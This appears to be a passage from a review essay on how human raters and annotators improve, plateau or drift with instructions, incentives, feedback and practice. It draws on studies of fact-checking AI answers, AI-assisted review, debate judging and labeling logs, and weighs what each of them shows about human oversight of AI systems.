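Raters more often have to apply someone else's definition than work out a hidden fact, such as whether a face is fake. For that kind of work, clear instructions can help more than any of the lessons above. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024) paid 307 people to label whether building entrances in 100 photographs were barrier-free for wheelchair users. They randomly varied the instructions. One version stated only the general standard, that a wheelchair user must be able to enter without help. Another gave complete rules, for example that a doorstep of up to 2 cm is acceptable and that a ramp must have a handrail. A third gave the rules without the 2 cm limit and the handrail requirement.

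Accuracy was 74.9% with the general standard, 76.8% with the incomplete rules and 85.6% with the complete ones. Half of the entrances were barrier-free, so the net detection rates were about 0.50, 0.54 and 0.71. Annotators took 2.95 seconds per image with the complete rules and 2.56 with the general standard. The time per correct label was about 3.4 seconds in both cases, but wrong labels fell from 25 per 100 images with the general standard to 14 with the complete rules.

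Some of this gain comes from the scoring, because Laux and colleagues set the reference labels with the same rules they gave to one group. An annotator with only the general standard might sensibly accept a gentle ramp without a handrail and be marked wrong under a rule they hadn't been given. The gain is still real for a company that wants labels to follow its own definition, but it doesn't mean that the annotators became better at judging whether a wheelchair user could get in.

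Laux and colleagues also offered half of the annotators in each group a £3 bonus on top of £4.50 if at least 8 of 10 randomly chosen labels were correct. The bonus raised accuracy from 78.2% to 80.1%, while time per image rose 27%, from 2.47 to 3.14 seconds. Group by group, the bonus made a significant difference only for annotators with the complete rules, who reached 86.7%. Only their accuracy clearly rose with the time they took. As with the trained people in the face experiment, extra care seems to have helped mainly those who knew what to check.

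The small gain suggests that lack of effort accounted for only a small share of the errors. But the incentive was fairly weak, because an annotator with 75% accuracy already had a slightly better than even chance of getting the £3. A stricter target might have produced a larger effect.

The annotators got faster as they worked through the images, and the speed gap between those with complete rules and those with the general standard narrowed. Accuracy also tended to rise, even though they got no feedback along the way. This seems to contradict the prediction that people without feedback improve only in speed, but most of the rise came from the barrier-free entrances, so the annotators may only have become more inclined to answer "barrier-free". The job also took less than five minutes on average, so the early gains may have come partly from getting used to the screen.

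### Help with judging an AI system's answers

In the experiments closest to the oversight problem, people judge answers to questions they could not easily answer themselves. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two such experiments for *Confirmation bias*. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language that very few people know. Each question had two possible answers, and the AI system's answer was right 75% of the time. Participants knew the system was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time."

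In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each, before and after a conversation with a chatbot. Half also read two arguments by the model beforehand, one for each answer. Considering the opposite view is an established way to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that fits one's beliefs.

Talking to the model raised people's accuracy from 55% to 71%, still below the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's answer. People who read both arguments reached 73% and the others 69%, but Recchia and colleagues found no significant overall benefit from the arguments. In an unplanned analysis, people who had read the arguments were more accurate on the questions the model got wrong. They moved less toward the model's answers in general, which helps when the model is wrong, but their stated probabilities were less accurate overall because the model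 was usually right.

Each person faced exactly one question on which the model's own answer was wrong, giving 192 chances to catch an error. People ended up with the right answer in 72 of these cases, or 38%. In 20 of the 72, the model had argued for the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, people had got the model to contradict itself or worked out the answer by questioning it in several ways. The overall accuracy implies that people also rejected about 18% of the model's correct answers, so their net detection rate was only about 0.2.

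Recchia and colleagues gave people far more time in the second study. They hired 106 freelancers to judge 48 answers each over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Half of the freelancers also received a list of AI-written questions to research, such as the exact meaning of a particular Lojban word. The lists did not help, as freelancers who had them were right 73% of the time and those without them 74%. Experts judged only about 40% of the suggested questions likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction, so the lists may have taken up time that people could have spent on better ideas of their own.

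After doing their research, people in both groups were more confident in the AI system's answer, even when it was wrong. They had probably found support for some of its individual claims and counted this in favor of its conclusion. For example, someone who checks that the statements in a legal argument are true can still miss a step that doesn't follow from them.

Money made no obvious difference in either study. In the first, telling people about a possible £6 bonus had no significant effect, but they could earn it only if an AI system improved by imitating their questioning, which was hard to aim for. In the second, Recchia and colleagues offered a later wave of freelancers $15 for each correct answer. Those without the lists scored 74% in both waves. The instructions changed at the same time, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pay, but it does suggest that these people were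 not holding back much effort.

Results from a small comparison group suggest that the limit may be higher for some people. Ten people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer, and they also averaged 73%. But two of them scored 88% and 90%, higher than any of the 106 freelancers who had seen the AI system's answers. This could partly be luck, since the group was so small. A further study could usefully test whether others can learn to research as those two did.

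None of this tests whether people can learn to judge AI answers with feedback. Recchia and colleagues changed what people were shown but did not train them by reviewing their earlier mistakes. Their main comparisons were also between groups, so they do not show whether a freelancer's verdicts improved between the first and the fortieth.

### Whether the gains last and carry over

Most of these experiments are too short to show a ceiling. Clark and colleagues scored each person on five texts, Milička and colleagues on 17 pairs, and Rehman and colleagues on 32 faces. A working rater may judge more items than that in a morning. When accuracy is still rising at the end of a session, as it seemed to be for people given feedback in the Czech experiment, nobody can tell whether it would have leveled off at 75% or 95%.

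In long sessions, tired people can get worse while they are still learning. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) reports that people could not distinguish AI-written news articles from human-written ones, and that their performance declined after about 30 items. The details are doubtful, because the paper reports 2,318 judgments in total by 1,054 people who each made at least five, which would come to more than 5,000. If the decline is real, researchers who test people only at the end of a long session could mistake tiredness for a ceiling. Retesting them after a night's sleep would distinguish the two.

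There is even less evidence on how long the gains last. Clark, Gray, Rehman, Milička and their colleagues all tested people in the same session as the training or feedback. Someone who has just seen a picture of a face with a middle tooth will look at teeth for the next ten minutes, but it is unknown whether they would still do so a month later, in the middle of other work. Forecasters kept some of the benefit of brief training for a year or more, but they had learned general habits of reasoning about probability, which may be easier to keep than a list of visual flaws.

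Training can also go out of date, even if people remember it. In Clark and colleagues' experiment, untrained workers did better than chance at detecting text from GPT-2, but not from GPT-3. Many of them were looking for bad spelling and grammar, which GPT-3 rarely produced. Something similar seems to have happened with faces. In an earlier study, untrained super-recognizers could detect fakes from the image generator StyleGAN2, but those Gray and colleagues tested on its successor, StyleGAN3, performed at chance until they were trained. Rehman and colleagues expect that trainers will have to revise their guidelines for future generators.

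The feedback group in the Czech experiment probably learned to recognize some habits of one version of GPT-4o responding to one fixed prompt. To find out how much of what they learned was general skill, researchers could train people on one model's texts and test them a month later, without feedback, on a newer model's texts. If accuracy fell back to 55%, companies would have to repeat the training with every release.

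Clear rules should stay useful longer than lists of flaws as AI systems change. The 2 cm limit for a doorstep doesn't depend on which system is in use, so an annotator who has learned it can keep applying it. The same should hold for a rater who has learned to check every figure in a summary against the source. A wrong figure in a newer model's summary may be harder to notice on a quick reading, but it will still differ from the source.

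## Raters tested again after more practice

Most of the training experiments lasted an hour or less, so they could not detect what people learn over weeks of work. Researchers can look for this slower learning by retesting the same pool of raters after more practice. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, did this at Google DeepMind. Their raters checked whether an AI system's statements were true, which is much closer to real oversight than guessing who wrote a paragraph.

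### Three waves of fact-checking

Jain and colleagues took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Raters searched online and then marked each sentence "accurate" or gave another verdict, such as "inaccurate", "unsupported" or "disputed". The researchers scored every verdict other than "accurate" as "inaccurate". Each reference label was the majority verdict of three people trained specifically in fact-checking.

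The raters had no such training. They came from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants, and had passed a screen for general competence. Before starting, they took a short tutorial and a quiz with immediate feedback. The researchers don't mention any feedback on the ratings that followed.

In the first wave, 475 people rated the sentences without AI help. The second wave used the same pool of people but covered only the 611 sentences on which an AI fact-checker was less confident. The third wave covered all 1,918 sentences again. In both later waves, some raters worked unaided while others saw material from the AI fact-checker.

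This fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, trained to split a sentence into claims, search the web, quote the best evidence and reach a verdict. Jain and colleagues ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and used the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict. Its confidence was 62% or lower on 280 sentences, and people also found these harder.

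The average accuracy of individual unaided raters rose on both sets of sentences:

| Sentences | First wave | Second wave | Third wave | AI fact-checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,918 | 75.1% | – | 82.7% | 87.7% |
| The 280 hard ones | – | 67.3% | 74.1% | 60.5% |

On the full set, errors fell from about 25 per 100 sentences to 17. Raters were still 5 points behind the AI fact-checker, down from almost 13 in the first wave. On the hard sentences, they were already ahead of it in the second wave, and their lead doubled.

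That lead matters because a developer can accept the AI's verdict where it is confident and pay people to check only the rest. The AI alone is 87.7% accurate. Having one second-wave rater judge each of the 280 hard sentences would raise accuracy to about 88.7%. With one third-wave rater, after the extra practice, it rises to 89.7%. Both gains may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences.

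### Whether practice caused the gain

Jain and colleagues attribute the improvement to practice. This is plausible, but every group practiced, so they cannot separate the effect of practice from that of everything else that changed between waves. They had already split the pool into ten groups for the second wave, and could have kept one more group away from the task until the third wave to compare its accuracy with that of the others.

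Raters also chose whether to come back, so part of the gain may have come from weaker raters dropping out. People who are good at fact-checking may well enjoy it more, and the researchers warn that the third wave had higher-performing raters. The researchers could have ruled this out by comparing each returning rater's new score with their earlier one.

It is also unclear how much practice the raters had. People rated an average of 42 sentences in the first wave, 36 in the second and 21 in an extra round before the third. Someone who joined all three would typically have rated only about 100 sentences before the third wave, or several hours of work. But some raters had also worked on fact-checking tasks for other teams. Those tasks may have involved thousands of sentences, or feedback and instruction that this study did not provide.

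Remembering particular sentences probably made little difference. A typical second-wave rater saw 36 of the 611 sentences, so only about 6% of the hard sentences in the third wave would have been familiar from the second.

A more serious possibility is that the unaided raters were more accurate only because they worked more slowly and checked more carefully. Raters completed 25.2 sentences per hour in the first wave and 13.0 in the third. But the later figure averages one unaided group with three groups that had AI help, and every kind of AI help slowed raters down in the second wave. It also doesn't fit well with the other third-wave numbers. If 471 people rated 28 sentences each in the 800 hours that the researchers recruited for, the rate would be 16.5 an hour. So it is hard to say whether, or how much, the unaided raters slowed down.

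A test of bonuses gives some reason to doubt that time and effort explain the gain. Alongside the second wave, Jain and colleagues offered another group of unaided raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they made at least six ratings and got at least 80% of them right. These raters worked more slowly, but their accuracy on the hard sentences was 68.9%, compared with 67.3% without the bonus. The difference was not statistically significant and was much smaller than the 6.8-point gain between the second and third waves. However, the target may have seemed too hard to reach for a typical rater, so an easier target might have had more effect.

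The bonus may have helped on sentences where the AI fact-checker was wrong. Unaided accuracy on these was 67.1% with the bonus and 61.4% without it. The difference was barely statistically significant, and the researchers made many comparisons, so it could easily be due to chance. The overall figures also imply that accuracy on the other hard sentences was about one percentage point lower with the bonus.

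Raters might instead have changed how they used the answer options. The researchers counted "can't confidently assess" as wrong, and "unsupported" as wrong if the sentence was accurate. A rater who chose these options less readily could score higher without getting better at telling accurate sentences from inaccurate ones. In signal detection terms, the rater's criterion would have changed, but d′ might not have. Separate results for accurate and inaccurate sentences would help settle this, but Jain and colleagues report only overall accuracy.

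If the improvement was real learning, it goes against the prediction that raters without feedback get faster but no better. Fact-checkers may be an exception because, unlike raters who have to judge an answer from its wording alone, they can supply some of their own feedback. Someone who looks up a claim often finds a source that settles it, and over time learns which searches and websites are worth trying.

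These results don't locate a plateau, because each set of sentences has only two comparable averages and both laws of practice have three unknown quantities. Curves that level off at 83% and at 95% could both pass through 75.1% and 82.7%. The researchers would need more waves of testing and a count of how many sentences each person had rated before each wave.

### AI help that stopped helping

Practice also seems to have changed what kind of AI help was useful. In the second wave, Jain and colleagues tried nine ways of presenting the AI fact-checker's output, and only one significantly raised accuracy on the hard sentences. Raters who saw the fact-checker's search results and selected quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict, were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 67.3% for unaided raters.

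Raters who saw more of the output often accepted the AI's mistakes. One group, which saw everything except the confidence score, was 86% accurate on the hard sentences where the AI was right, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. But its overall accuracy was only 69.8%, so it must have scored about 45% on the sentences where the AI was wrong, compared with 61.5% for unaided raters. This is over-reliance, which means accepting an assistant's wrong answers when people would have avoided them on their own.

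Raters who saw only the search results and quotations had to reach their own verdict. Their accuracy rose to 79.3% where the AI was right and did not fall where it was wrong, at 64.0%. The quotations may have helped even when the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion from them.

Another group saw one AI argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was not. They did not over-rely on the AI, but they were right only 64.9% of the time, no better than raters working unaided. They had about twice as much text to read as any other group, and many may have stopped paying attention to it.

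By the third wave, search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference. The AI's full output, with its verdict and confidence score, now lowered accuracy on the hard sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

A likely reason is that practiced raters made fewer mistakes for the AI to correct and had more right answers that it could lead them to abandon. On the hard sentences, the AI was about 7 points less accurate than the average unaided rater in the second wave and almost 14 points less accurate in the third. Practiced raters could probably also find much of the evidence themselves, since without help they did about as well as the second-wave raters who had been given it.

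Individual raters were not much more accurate with both help and practice. In the extra round before the third wave, which was open to all previous participants, raters who saw the search results and quotations were right 75.1% of the time. Individuals may level off at around 75% on these sentences. Errors in the reference labels don't explain that limit, since majority votes of the same raters matched the labels more often. Still, a few similar averages are weak evidence of a ceiling, especially when the raters had so little recorded practice.

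The loss of benefit from the quotations is also less certain than the harm from the full output. The second-wave benefit had a p-value of 0.023, meaning chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 2% of the time. With nine kinds of help tested, one such result is not very surprising. The researchers do not report a direct test of whether the benefit changed between waves, so luck in the earlier result may explain some of the apparent decline. The harm from the full output had a p-value of 0.004, which is harder to attribute to chance.

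Developers who give raters an AI assistant should therefore test it again as the raters improve. If they test it only on new raters, they may keep using a tool that makes experienced raters worse. Occasionally having raters work through a batch of sentences without the assistant would be enough to check, as long as the developers know the right answers.

### Repeated grading of spine scans

A smaller medical study, which followed the same few people over many rounds, also found that machine help became less useful. For *Annotating Ambiguous Images*, Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues (2023) hired five workers without medical training to grade height loss in 3,761 vertebrae on images from CT scans. The researchers excluded the work of one person who failed to reach the required standard. The other four completed 80 rounds between them.

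In about half of the rounds, a neural network proposed a grade for each image. The screen then grouped images by proposed grade, so workers could accept most of a group at once and correct the exceptions. In the other rounds, they graded every image themselves.

Schmarje and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of real cases that a worker finds with the share of the worker's positive calls that are correct. They averaged it over the four grades, so the most common grade, which covered about 90% of the vertebrae, counted no more than the others. The proposals added 3.27 points out of 100 in the first three rounds but only 0.41 in the last three. The time the proposals saved also fell, from 13.49 minutes to 4.55.

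As on the hard sentences in the DeepMind study, the network performed worse than the people it was helping. On a standard set of test images, it scored 57, while the workers averaged 63 without its suggestions. Once the workers had learned the task, they had little need for those suggestions.

The results are shaky, however. Over the whole project, scores rose by 6.79 points without proposals and by 9.19 with them. If the proposals had become less useful, scores should have risen more without them. The researchers may have used different starting points for the two comparisons, but they don't explain the mismatch. Workers also graded the same vertebrae in every round, so they may have remembered some of the difficult ones. With only four people, one unusual learner could change the averages considerably.

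### Judges who spent months on debates

Studies of debate could provide better learning curves, because some judges worked for months. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had 19 people serve as debaters and judges between February and August 2023. Two debaters who had read a science fiction story argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge, who had not read the story, chose between the answers using only the debaters' arguments and short quotations.

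These judges had unusually good conditions for learning. They found out the correct answer after every debate, and the whole group met regularly to discuss debates that had gone wrong. This is close to the prompt, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein considered necessary for expertise. Michael and colleagues do not report accuracy by session, so their results don't show whether the judges improved. They did release their debates, so someone could check if the data include dates.

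The researchers do report how much judges differed. Average accuracy in debates between people was 84%, and every judge in the better half reached at least 90%. The top two judged 36 debates between them and were right in all of them. Two judges of average accuracy would do this about once in 530 attempts. But the researchers picked out the top two after seeing the results, which makes a perfect record less surprising.

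Their statistical model, which allows for luck, suggests a narrower range of skill. It estimates that a judge one standard deviation above average would be right about 90% of the time, and a judge one standard deviation below about 79%. Some of this difference could come from practice, since people worked at different speeds or joined at different times, but it could equally come from ability.

The judges' mistakes suggest they had room to improve. In 38% of the debates they got wrong, the judge had missed a clear argument by the honest debater. In 25%, the judge had stopped after a single round, before either side could answer the other. Some debates had both problems. A judge could learn to avoid these mistakes without knowing more about the stories. Michael and colleagues expect that further training would help.

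Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) deliberately avoided this kind of learning in a later study with AI debaters, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They trained 30 human judges, kept 21 and then gave them no more feedback. The judges were 86% to 92% accurate in successive batches of debates that they read without asking questions. These figures do not form a learning curve, because the researchers changed the questions, the AI models and the instructions to the debaters between batches.

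Khan and colleagues also tested "consultancy", in which the judge hears from a single AI system that argues for the wrong answer half of the time. Judges' accuracy varied more in consultancies than in debates, mainly because some judges were much better than others at resisting a consultant that argued for the wrong answer.

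## Records of annotation work and audited review

Logs of what professional annotators labeled, and when, can cover months of real work, far more than the studies described so far. But everyone in them practiced, so there is no comparison group, and often nobody has established the right answers. A log may therefore show exactly how much faster annotators became, but not whether they became more accurate.

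The largest of these records comes from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) analyzed almost nine million pieces of work on images. Some workers described parts of an image in short phrases, some wrote questions and answers about an image, and others checked whether those answers were right. The description job ran for nine months, and the other two ran for three months. The busiest 1% of describers each worked the equivalent of about 45 eight-hour days.

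### How much faster people get

Workers who checked answers took 4.5 seconds per check at first and less than 3.4 seconds by the end. Hata and colleagues see a power law in the average times, but averaging over many people can produce a power law even if no individual's times follow one.

Much of the gain in speed can come early. Räbiger, Saygın and Spiliopoulou (2018) examined the work of 44 computer science students who had labeled tweets about a US presidential debate (*How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?*). The students' time per tweet fell steeply over roughly the first 25 tweets and then stayed about level.

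Räbiger and colleagues also suspect that the first 25 labels were less reliable. They trained simple programs to predict each student's labels, using either easy or difficult tweets as examples. The programs trained on easy tweets did better in 36 of 54 comparisons using labels from the second 25 tweets, but in only 13 using labels from the first 25, where most of the rest were ties. Careless early labels could have hidden the advantage of easy tweets. This test measures reliability only indirectly, since a student who makes the same mistake every time is also easy to predict. The 54 comparisons also reuse the same students and tweets.

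Translation checkers also get faster with practice. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) had people mark errors in German translations under two sets of instructions. With the simpler instructions, people marked each error as minor or major and then scored the passage. With the detailed ones, they also classified every error. People got 0.17 seconds faster with each passage they completed under the simpler instructions and 0.20 seconds faster under the detailed ones.

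These figures average the change from beginning to end over all the passages, so they don't show when the gains came. The trend also can't continue for long. A typical annotator took 34 seconds per passage with the simpler instructions, and if that time kept falling by 0.17 seconds with each passage, it would reach zero after another 200.

Kocmi and colleagues also replaced parts of some translations with random words, so they knew where those errors were. Annotators marked them 56% of the time with the simpler instructions and 76% of the time with the detailed ones. People using the simpler instructions gave the damaged version a lower score 86% of the time, so they often noticed that something was wrong even when they didn't mark it. Comparing how many planted errors people caught early and late in the job would show whether they had become faster by reading less carefully.

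People also speed up on tasks that take minutes. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026) studied 25 people labeling dialogues in which someone tries to influence a teenager. Each person labeled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others, then the first 30 again from scratch. The average time per repeated dialogue fell 11%, from 6.56 to 5.86 minutes. Remembering the dialogues may explain some of this, but not all, because people also got faster over the dialogues they saw only once.

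### Months of work at the same accuracy

Accuracy in the Mechanical Turk record hardly changed. Hata and colleagues counted a description or an answer as correct if most of the workers who checked it accepted it. These verdicts matched the researchers' own on 98.2% of 1,000 items. Among people who completed at least 100 tasks, accuracy fell from 97.9% to 96.6% for descriptions and from 88.4% to 87.5% for questions and answers. The checkers agreed with the majority 88.1% of the time at first and 89.0% at the end.

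Hata and colleagues describe a very brief learning curve in the workers' quality over the first few tasks, followed by steady performance. For the people writing questions, average accuracy on the first five tasks, which took about 20 minutes, predicted accuracy on the last tenth of their work with an average error of 3.4 percentage points. Assuming that everyone would perform at the group average gave an error of 6.9 points.

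These results don't show that people reach their ceiling in 20 minutes. The describers had almost no room to improve. The question writers had more, but they lost points on questions the image may not answer, such as why a man was angry. Practice can't make those questions answerable, although a writer could learn to avoid them. If the checkers' own votes counted toward the majority, their agreement with it is also less impressive than it looks, because three people answering at random would each match the majority 75% of the time.

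The workers were also a selected group. They needed a 95% approval rating from earlier jobs to join, and the figures leave out everyone who stopped before 100 tasks.

Accuracy can also stay steady while the work gets worse. As describers gained experience, their phrases became slightly more repetitive, and about 7% of the describers ended up writing sentences so general that they would fit almost any image. Their accuracy didn't fall, because the sentences were true. A rater who writes "could be more detailed" under every AI answer would be hard to catch for the same reason.

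Hata and colleagues tested whether workers were doing just enough to get paid. They gave 1,134 new workers batches of image checks that included a few questions with known answers. To be sure of payment, some workers had to get 96% of their recent known-answer questions right and others 70%. Some could see their score and the requirement, while the rest learned only whether their work was accepted.

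Average accuracy was between 93% and 95% in all four groups, with no significant differences. Workers who couldn't meet the high standard tended to leave instead of improving. When the requirement was 96% and workers could see their score, 200 of 267 stopped once they fell below 96%. A company's average accuracy could therefore rise under a strict standard because weaker raters quit.

The experiment is a weak test of whether feedback helps, because workers could see from their score how many answers were wrong but not which ones. The known-answer questions were also obvious. In one, workers had to say whether "a very tall sailboat" described a picture of a woman in a white dress. Most mistakes on questions like that are probably slips, and people have little to learn from them.

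Large declines within a session seem to be rare, at least on easy material. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examined logs from 2,571 crowd workers who each labeled 200 images with known categories. Between the first half of the session and the second, 18 workers, or 0.7%, lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. An average over the whole session would hide changes like those of one worker, who improved over the first few images, was almost perfect for most of the session, got worse in the second half and then partly recovered.

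### When people label the same dialogues twice

The social-influence study tests judgment better because its task is much harder than checking a picture. Markiewicz and colleagues asked annotators which of 20 techniques, such as flattery or showing disappointment, appeared in each dialogue. Each dialogue had five annotators: a psychologist, a communication expert, a teacher, a parent and an adolescent. The psychologists and communication experts counted as experts.

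The 25 annotators agreed with one another about as much at the end as at the beginning. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement that is 1 when everyone agrees, went from 0.319 to 0.327, not a significant change. It rose from 0.383 to 0.405 among experts and fell from 0.290 to 0.286 among non-experts. The experts may have learned a little more, but a rise of 0.02 is weak evidence of that.

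Experts also listed more possible consequences per dialogue in the second round, 3.27 on average, up from 2.28, while non-experts stayed at about 2.5. Markiewicz and colleagues take this as a sign of growing competence. It could be, since someone who knows the field can connect new examples to more of what they already know. But a longer list isn't always better, and the study had no reference labels to check the lists against.

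The annotators' average certainty about their answers rose from 3.67 to 3.92 on a five-point scale, and they rated themselves more competent at recognizing influence. These self-ratings are poor evidence of skill, because Clark and colleagues' workers also gained far more confidence than accuracy from their practice passages.

Markiewicz and colleagues lacked reference labels, so they used the annotators' work to teach AI models. With 30 labeled dialogues as examples, a model matched the labels on other dialogues slightly better when the examples came from the second round. Its score, which measures the overlap between two sets of techniques, was 0.536 instead of 0.521. But the same 25 people had also labeled those other dialogues. If they had developed shared habits during the main job, their later labels would match that work better whether or not the habits were good.

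On average, annotators kept only 65% of their technique labels between rounds, and 41% for "liking", which is hard to define. Their agreement with their own earlier labels was 0.44. They probably wouldn't agree much more with other people than with themselves, so agreement between annotators may have little room to rise until each annotator becomes more consistent.

Low self-agreement seems to be common. *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* found that people labeling hate speech agreed with their own earlier labels significantly less than researchers usually assume. Kocmi and colleagues had translation annotators repeat their work two months later. With the simpler instructions, the correlation between a person's old and new scores was 0.40, below the 0.48 between two different groups of annotators. People who learn something should change some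 of their labels, so not all of this inconsistency is bad, but without reference labels a correction looks the same as a new mistake.

### A project in which agreement fell

In one project, annotators got faster while their agreement fell sharply. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) analyzed logs from three students who labeled 3,565 Setswana tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or impossible to judge. All three were native speakers of Setswana, a language of southern Africa. After a training round, they worked through seven batches of about 500 tweets.

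The students' typical time between one label and the next fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch. Their agreement, measured with a version of kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Rushing doesn't seem to explain this drop. The largest gain in speed came between the first and second batches, when agreement held steady. Agreement fell most between the fourth and fifth, from 0.82 to 0.64, after speed had leveled off. The students also spent about as long on the tweets they disagreed about as on the others.

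Abdulmumin and colleagues think the students became less engaged. They cite runs of identical labels, whose average length grew from 1.4 or 1.5 in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. Two of the students also produced more runs of five or more, mainly from the fifth batch onward.

These runs are weaker evidence than they seem. In the finished data, about 43% of tweets are neutral, 42% negative and 15% positive. If tweets came in random order, an attentive annotator who used the labels in those proportions would produce runs averaging about 1.6 tweets. An average of 1.9 could mean that the annotator was clicking without reading, or just that they had started using "positive" less often.

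The strongest pattern in the logs concerns when the three students labeled the same tweet:

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

In the first two batches, the students labeled a given tweet less than a day apart on average, but by the seventh the gap was more than 20 days. Abdulmumin and colleagues link this to the university calendar. The fifth batch coincided with tests and deadlines, and the last ran into preparation for the end of the semester, so the students had to work when they could. In their account, people have similar energy and ideas about borderline cases when they label a tweet at the same time, but not when they label it weeks apart.

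The number of tweets in each row suggests another explanation. All three students reached 901 tweets within the same minute, more than seven times as many as in the next 59 minutes. People who chose their own hours would rarely do this by chance, so the students must often have gone through a batch together. The labeling tool hid their labels from one another, but they attended the same university and could have talked in the same room. If they did, the early agreement came partly from discussion, and 0.60 may be closer to what three independent readers would have reached all along.

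The cause of the decline can't be determined from the logs, but it matters to anyone who wants to prevent one. Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend having everyone finish a batch within a set period. That could produce better labels if the students were tired or had forgotten the rules, but if they had been conferring, it might raise agreement without improving the labels. An expert could relabel a random sample of early and late tweets to check whether the students' accuracy had changed.

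### When the standard moves

In one experiment in Beck (2025), *Improving Annotation Quality*, a dissertation on labeling, raters became less likely to mark statements as hateful or offensive as the task went on. The effect was small but statistically significant.

In signal detection terms, this could be a shift in the criterion with no loss of skill. People may get used to offensive language, or they may see worse examples and start reserving the label for those. If they had been flagging too much at first, the change would make their labels more accurate. Either way, it is a problem for a company that uses such labels to compare AI models, because if raters always see one model's outputs first and another's last, the second will seem less offensive than it is.

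Showing outputs in random order solves this problem, because the drift then affects all the models about equally. It doesn't help with comparisons between months. For those, researchers can secretly show raters some old items again. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) did this with two people who judged whether certain contrasting phrases in research papers were annoying. One gave 61 of 80 repeated items the same label as before, and the other gave 67 the same label.

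Among phrases from 2026 papers, the share that the second annotator marked as annoying rose from 5.6% in one batch to 10.0% in the next. The annotator labeled the two batches on different days, and the share stayed flat within each. A manager who compared only the start and end of the job might have mistaken this sudden rise for gradual drift and blamed tiredness.

A change of staff can also look like drift. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an AI system that interviews job applicants by video. Three reviewers scored 2,611 recordings between March and August 2026. One reviewer covered the whole period, working alone until late May, when a much stricter colleague joined and took about half of the recordings. The new reviewer scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower, so this arrival alone would have lowered the average by about 0.4. The raw scores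 flattened, but scores adjusted for the change of reviewers rose by 0.53 standard deviations over the period.

The adjustment assumes that each reviewer stays equally strict throughout. If the reviewer who was there from the start had become more lenient with experience, the adjusted scores would have risen even if the system hadn't improved. Leniency is less likely to explain the whole rise because users' support tickets about interviews also fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical problems. But most raters' work has no such outside evidence to check it against. When the raters and the AI system may both be changing, it is impossible to separate the two changes using scores from live work unless someone keeps either the raters or the system fixed.

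### A record with an audit

Some projects score raters against expert labels more than once. In *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour*, Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues (2026) had seven graduate students in clinical programs label AI replies to people seeking mental-health support, attend a workshop about their disagreements and then label again. Six of the seven moved closer to the experts' labels, by 0.8 to 7.8 percentage points. Because there were only two rounds, with a workshop between them, this is better evidence that instruction helps than that practice does.

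Meta's production record is much longer. Luo and Gao describe reviewers who read conversations between customers and an AI agent that answers for a business. The reviewers decide, for example, whether the agent failed at something it should have been able to do, or whether the business had never supplied the information it needed. An AI judge labels each conversation separately. If the two disagree, a stronger reviewer sees both labels and the judge's reasoning and makes the final decision. Top annotators then audit a sample of the decisions, and experts can overrule them.

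Luo and Gao tracked the reviewers' net detection rate (sensitivity minus false-alarm rate) on four questions for one agent in one region. Over four and a half months, the rate rose by 0.11 to 0.16 on every question. On the question of whether the agent itself had failed, it rose from about 0.46 to about 0.62, as inferred from the AI judge's scores and the gap between the judge and the reviewers.

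For about ten weeks after that, the reviewers' rates hardly changed, with no reading moving by more than 0.05. This is the clearest plateau in any of these records, and it was well below a perfect score.

Practice is only one possible cause of the earlier improvement. During the same months, Meta revised its labeling guidelines, trained its reviewers, released new versions of the AI judge and changed which conversations it audited. Clearer guidelines can raise everyone's accuracy in a day. Meta also reassigned reviewers after biweekly tests, which may have raised the average accuracy too.

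Problems on two other products show how much such changes can matter. After one measured drop in quality, an investigation helped reviewers raise the share of failed conversations they caught from 58% to 80%. After another drop, the share of missing-information cases they caught rose from 24% to 81%. Luo and Gao don't report false alarms for these cases, so some of the gain may have come from flagging more. Still, people rarely triple their detection rate through repetition alone, so it is more likely that reviewers had misunderstood a rule or followed an outdated one.

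The AI judge improved on all four questions during the same months as the reviewers, and by more. It then leveled off during the same ten weeks, apart from a partial decline on one question. The judge doesn't get better through practice as a person does, so something else must explain its gains. It used the same guidelines and reference labels as the reviewers, and corrections from their disagreements fed back to both. If those shared materials had stopped improving, both would have leveled off together, even if individual reviewers could still have learned more.

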